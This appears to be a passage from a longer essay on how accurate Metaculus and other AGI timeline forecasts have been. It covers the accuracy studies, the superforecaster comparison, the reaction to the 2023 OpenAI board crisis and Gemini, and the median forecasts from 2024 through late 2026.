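The community's forecasts on AI were about as accurate as a coin toss from six months out, which Grilo thought might be what Raveh had in mind. This is a reason to trust the AGI medians less, because they are also community forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction did far better on the same questions.

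But the samples are tiny. One forecast of 90% for something that didn't happen scores 0.81. If one of the 13 questions in the one-year row was a miss like that, removing it would lower the mean from 0.254 to 0.208. The three-year row has only one question, and the community gave the actual outcome a 46% chance. Grilo also warned that long-running questions more often resolve "no", which makes a low score easier to get, so the rows aren't equally difficult. He didn't think the forecasts should be ignored, and pointed out that Epoch AI had given Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among the judgment-based forecasts in its timelines review, less than it gave Samotsvety but more than it gave several well-known individual forecasts.

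A second study that summer, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), found that the tournament's forecasts narrowly beat chance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, had commissioned the tournament in 2019, with prize money, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range. On the log score, where an even spread gets zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus.

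Prieto was mainly looking for bias and found none overall, but did find some in individual categories. AI systems did better on benchmarks than forecasters had expected, while computing power and the number of new papers grew less than expected. Taken at face value, the benchmark result would suggest that a system should pass the weak question's tests sooner than forecast. No single system has passed them all, which is another hint that a lack of raw ability isn't the obstacle.

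More forecasters didn't help. Scores were no better on questions with more participants, at least between 25 and 100 people, so there is little reason to trust the weak median more because 747 people had contributed to it. (Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, so his results may flatter the community forecast.)

Neither study can show much about forecasts that run for decades. Grilo had only eight questions, across all subjects, with forecasts made five years ahead, and none was about AI. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year, but forecasters on the strong question were looking eight years ahead on average, and some much further. Most of Prieto's questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

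Relying on the AGI questions themselves would bias an early track record. A question about when something will happen resolves only once it happens, so the early results would all come from events that came early. A median also can't be graded alone. It gives a 50% chance that the event happens by that date, so The Decoder's January 2026 median gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not a system arrived by then.

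### The superforecasters' later dates

Metaculus's own record gives little basis for judging its forecasts, but forecasters with better records disagreed with them. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 2060, when Metaculus's medians were 2028 for weaker criteria than the tournament's and 2040 for stronger ones. By the time of The Decoder's article, the gap between the superforecasters' median and Metaculus's median for the stronger criteria had grown from 20 years to about 29. Only Metaculus's median had changed, because the tournament's forecasts were final on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. It is unknown how far the superforecasters would have moved theirs.

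The superforecasters were also confident, which will eventually make their forecasts easier to check. Hadshar gives their 90% range as 2035 to 2120, so a typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance to a qualifying system arriving before 2035. The experts' range started in 2029. If a system passes the tournament's tests in the early 2030s, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' forecasts.

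One reason tournament participants gave for expecting later dates was that Metaculus's AI forecasts tend to be too early. There was little evidence for this. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions had found weak, inconclusive signs of such a bias, and Prieto's sample shows no bias overall and a bias toward late dates on benchmark questions.

However, the superforecasters' records are mostly in geopolitics and economics, and there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to AI or to forecasts this far ahead. Four months of discussion narrowed the spread of their median dates by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts grew by 35%. But because the superforecasters had debated each other, their growing agreement isn't independent confirmation.

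The definition of AGI affected the superforecasters' answers even more than it affects forecasts on Metaculus. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The same respondents had given the tournament's "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. They evidently expected a machine to pass the tests long before it could take over everyone's work. In a comment on Leong's post, David Mathers had similarly noted that people only presume that passing the Metaculus tests would come with the changes they care about.

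Some of the survey answers are inconsistent, however. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100.

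## October to December 2023: the OpenAI board crisis, Gemini and the year-end forecasts

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board suddenly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had been less than candid with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in response. A few days later Microsoft announced that both men were joining it to run a new AI research unit, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to resign unless the board reversed its decision, and both men were back at the company ten days after the dismissal, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*.

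Metaculus had questions about the crisis within a day. *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (Metaculus, 2023) opened on 20 November with a deadline of 1 December. Its 59 forecasters gave a final probability of 93%, and most of the board did leave. On *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (Metaculus, 2023), which also covered joining a competitor, 130 forecasters ended at 0.1%, and the question resolved "no". On *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* (Metaculus), 179 forecasters ended at 99%, and the question resolved "yes". RyanBeck (2023) asked whether OpenAI's staff would shrink to 600, 300 or 100 people by the new year, but it stayed above 600.

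These final figures overstate the forecasters' foresight, since some of the news was already out. Metaculus's baseline score covers a question's whole lifetime. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0, and certainty in the right answer gives 100. The crowd scored 75.6 on the board question, the same as someone who gave the right answer an 84% chance throughout. It scored 96.3 on the question about a rival company, but that question ran until the end of 2024, so most of the score comes from the year after Altman's return.

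### Q* and the AGI medians

Reuters reported that a breakthrough, an OpenAI model called Q* that had learned to do mathematics, had led to Altman's dismissal. That would have been a reason to expect AGI sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) reported that traders on the play-money site Manifold thought Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the firing. In the largest market on why the board had acted, nearly all the leading answers were versions of one explanation, that Altman had manipulated the board to get rid of board member Helen Toner. In a second market, hardly anyone with a strong position was betting on a discovery of AGI.

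No reading of either AGI question has been found from the days just before or after 17 November, so it is unknown whether the medians moved during the crisis.

The closest is a remark by the physicist Max Tegmark in *2023 in AI predictions*, a list of other people's forecasts. Tegmark said the time left to weak AGI on Metaculus had fallen from 20 years to 3 in 18 months. The list puts this under November 2026, apparently the target date, which would date the remark to November 2023. But the weak median was already less than ten years away 18 months earlier, in May 2022. It was last 20 years away at the start of April 2022, just before the steep drop. His "3 years" is also too rough to show any movement in the autumn of 2023.

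### Whether Gemini should have moved the forecasts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its Gemini models on 6 December. Metaculus' *What MMLU benchmark score will Google DeepMind's Gemini model have on release?* (2023) had opened on 27 October. MMLU is the collection of exams on which the strong question requires a 90% average. The Gemini question drew nine forecasters, while more than 300 people had already forecast when a machine would pass all the strong question's tests.

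Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (Bouchard, 2023) debated what Gemini meant for AGI. On 8 December, a user named JWS wrote that Google had released a model inferior to GPT-4, promised a better one the next year, and exaggerated Gemini's abilities in a demonstration. He reasoned that since a massive leap would have led people to move their AGI dates earlier, a disappointment should lead them to move those dates later.

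He was right about the direction. A sound forecast can't drift predictably, so if good news would raise a forecaster's probability, its absence has to lower it. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, disagreed about the size. He thought that the revision should be small, because a mild disappointment had been likely and a leap unlikely. Let *q* be the chance of a leap, *r* the amount by which a leap would raise her probability of AGI by some year, and *d* the amount by which it falls otherwise. Then

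$$q\,r = (1-q)\,d$$

If a forecaster gave a leap a 10% chance, and it would have raised her forecast from 30% to 57%, then its absence lowers it only to 27%.

The same formula also gives JWS some support. Before the release, traders on Manifold had given about an 80% chance that Gemini would beat GPT-4. When good news is that likely, its absence should lower a probability by four times as much as its arrival would have raised it. But Greenblatt also thought that a model only somewhat better than GPT-4 shouldn't have changed anyone's dates much, and four times a small amount may still be small. The market hadn't given up on Gemini either; it had only fallen to about 60%. (JWS had his doubts about that market, because it seemed to depend on results from a set of school mathematics problems.)

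JWS accepted the point about asymmetry but thought that anyone who had put a lot of probability on 2024 still had to say where it should go now. He thought the revision should be large for "the ~20%" expecting weak AGI that year. However, the 20% was a share of the combined probability, not of the forecasters. It could have come from everyone giving 2024 a one-in-five chance, in which case there was no separate group that expected weak AGI that year and needed to make a large revision.

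Greenblatt expected GPT-5 to provide the next large piece of evidence within one to two years, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had both been informative even to people who followed the field closely.

### The December reading of the weak question

In the same comment, JWS recorded the weak question's median forecast as March 2026, with about 13% of the probability on dates before December 2023, about 20% on 2024 and about 16% on 2025.

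The 13% isn't necessarily a mistake, though he found it laughable. The question resolves to the date a system was first publicly described, so a forecaster who suspected that GPT-4 would eventually qualify could reasonably put some probability on March 2023. Greenblatt thought that the version of GPT-4 that can process images probably met the Winograd and SAT tests already, and might manage *Montezuma's Revenge*. Whether it could pass the Turing test depended on how skilled the judges were and whether anyone trained a model for it. Still, 13% seems high for a system that nobody had shown passing all four tests. Without that 13%, the median would have been around August 2026, assuming probability accumulated as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

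JWS put the chance of a qualifying system in the next two years at about 0 to 1%. No system had resolved the question by the end of 2025, but this is only mild evidence for his view over the crowd's. With the 13% left out, the crowd had given that outcome a 59% chance, so he had rated it less than twice as likely as they had.

### Whether forecasters read the criteria

JWS defended his low number by arguing that language models are close to the worst possible systems for a Turing test, and by citing an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, sometimes did better than language models. ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5, and better than GPT-4 with poor prompts, but GPT-4 with its best prompt did clearly better than ELIZA.

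His second reason was that the SAT criterion required a model to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Nobody outside a model's developer could check this, because developers train their models on nearly everything they can collect and seldom disclose what that includes.

Greenblatt suggested using an SAT exam written after the training data ended. This would show that the model hadn't memorized the answers, but it wouldn't satisfy the criterion, which limits how much the model may have practiced. JWS replied that the limit was "in black and white" and that he would be very upset to lose points because someone relaxed it. A developer could in principle meet the limit by filtering the exams out of its training data and then making a credible statement about that data.

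Commenters on *2023 in AI predictions* discussed a similar challenge, in which an AI has to finish the video game *Ocarina of Time* with less than 100 hours of practice on Zelda games and no guides. One of them thought this was unlikely to happen soon, partly because a developer would have to train a new model without any material about Zelda, and the task had no obvious economic value. He didn't think the game was too hard, and gave an AI roughly a 25% chance of finishing it within two years if someone made a serious effort.

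JWS concluded from this that many people were forecasting AGI from "vibes" without looking at the criteria. Greenblatt's own response was slight evidence for this. He had called the forecast broadly reasonable, but when JWS quoted the ten-exam limit to him, he said it changed his view of how soon the question would resolve. He also took the limit as a sign that the criteria were poor. JWS did not think poor criteria excused the forecasts, because anyone who expects AGI soon but doubts that it will meet the criteria should give a later date.

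The scoring system may have encouraged carelessness too. Under Metaculus's old rules, forecasters could gain points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Astral Codex Ten explained that someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would therefore outscore someone who spent an hour on one. Metaculus had just introduced two separate scores to address this, but neither offers much early reward on a question that may stay open for decades.

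David Mathers returned to the subject in 2024, when the two medians were 2027 and 2032. He thought it unclear whether people were forecasting the criteria or their own idea of AGI, and he considered both questions bad in any case. All their tasks are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to replace most office workers, whose jobs include long-running projects. But a very powerful system could also exist for some time before either question resolves, because both require somebody to build a system that doesn't reveal itself as an AI. A judge could identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, since it would refuse and lecture the judge.

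### The forecasts at the turn of the year

As of 3 January 2024, the strong median was 8 years away, or around the start of 2032, according to a chart by ARK Invest. ARK, an investment manager that bets heavily on new technology, presented the chart as evidence that AI was accelerating faster than forecasters had anticipated.

The chart has four earlier figures, of 80, 50, 34 and 18 years, and marks the arrival of GPT-3, Google's conversational model LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Other readings help match the figures to dates. The 80 years appears to be the average before GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It can't be a reading of the strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened only that August. ARK notes that it derived some of its estimates from forecasts on a weaker benchmark. The 50 years fits the rest of 2020, since *Shrinking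 AGI timelines*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, also gives a median of 50 years for that year. The 34 years fits the spring of 2022, when Google presented LaMDA 2, and the 18 years fits the months before ChatGPT.

If this matching is right, the first drop on the chart depends on ARK's own conversion. It would also mean that ChatGPT didn't cause the fall from 34 years to 18, because the median had already reached 2040 by July 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

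On 29 January 2024, *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, from AI Impacts, gave a range of 2031 to 2038 for human-level AI across the prediction markets and forecasting sites the organisation knew of. It cautioned that a market can't reward people for correctly predicting an event that prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI might cause human extinction.

Individual forecasts varied far more. In *2023 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk expects that in less than three years AI will be able to discover new physics, while the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to need centuries to surpass people at almost all tasks. One reader complained that the list leaned toward short timelines. Its compiler conceded the selection effect and said long timelines hadn't stood out because they had seemed like the default.

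A survey of researchers avoids some of that problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of people who had published AI research when machines would do every task better or more cheaply than humans. 80,000 Hours reports that the median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. Over roughly the same time, Metaculus's median forecast for strong AGI fell by about eight years, from 2040 to 2032.

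The survey is useful evidence that opinions really changed. Grace's team chose whom to invite, so an influx of newcomers can't explain the 13-year shift as it might on Metaculus. But the two surveys didn't have identical respondents, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

The dates themselves deserve less trust. The researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI would be able to automate all occupations by 2079, which is hard to reconcile with their date of 2047 for all tasks, since occupations are made up of tasks. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023 they moved that date to 2025, although AI could arguably already do it.

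80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and it notes that the tournament's superforecasters gave much later dates, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. It describes the two definitions of AGI as the same, but the tournament's did not require a robot, so the disagreement is larger than the comparison suggests.

### The strong question since 2023

By early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The date had moved both ways in the meantime. (The figure for the start of 2025 is secondhand, from Longterm Wiki.)

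| Date of reading | Strong median | Years away | Quartiles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2024 | about the start of 2032 | 8 | not given | ARK Invest |
| start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | October 2026, April 2038 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | October 2028, June 2045 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
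| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| July to October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 to 4.4 | March 2028, October 2036 | Metaculus |
| early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 | not given | Metaculus |

The latest median is eleven days later than the February 2025 median. In between, the median date rose by more than three years and then fell back.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, within the period Greenblatt had named. The forecast date moved later between the readings before and after the release, but those readings are eight months apart, too far to isolate the model's effect. About 300 people joined the question during those months, and Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that around 40 people would have been enough to shift the median. On a separate question, 121 people had forecast whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of the release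 that GPT-5 was AGI, and Metaculus resolved it "no".

The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 10 October 2026. The strong question was still open a month after that date.
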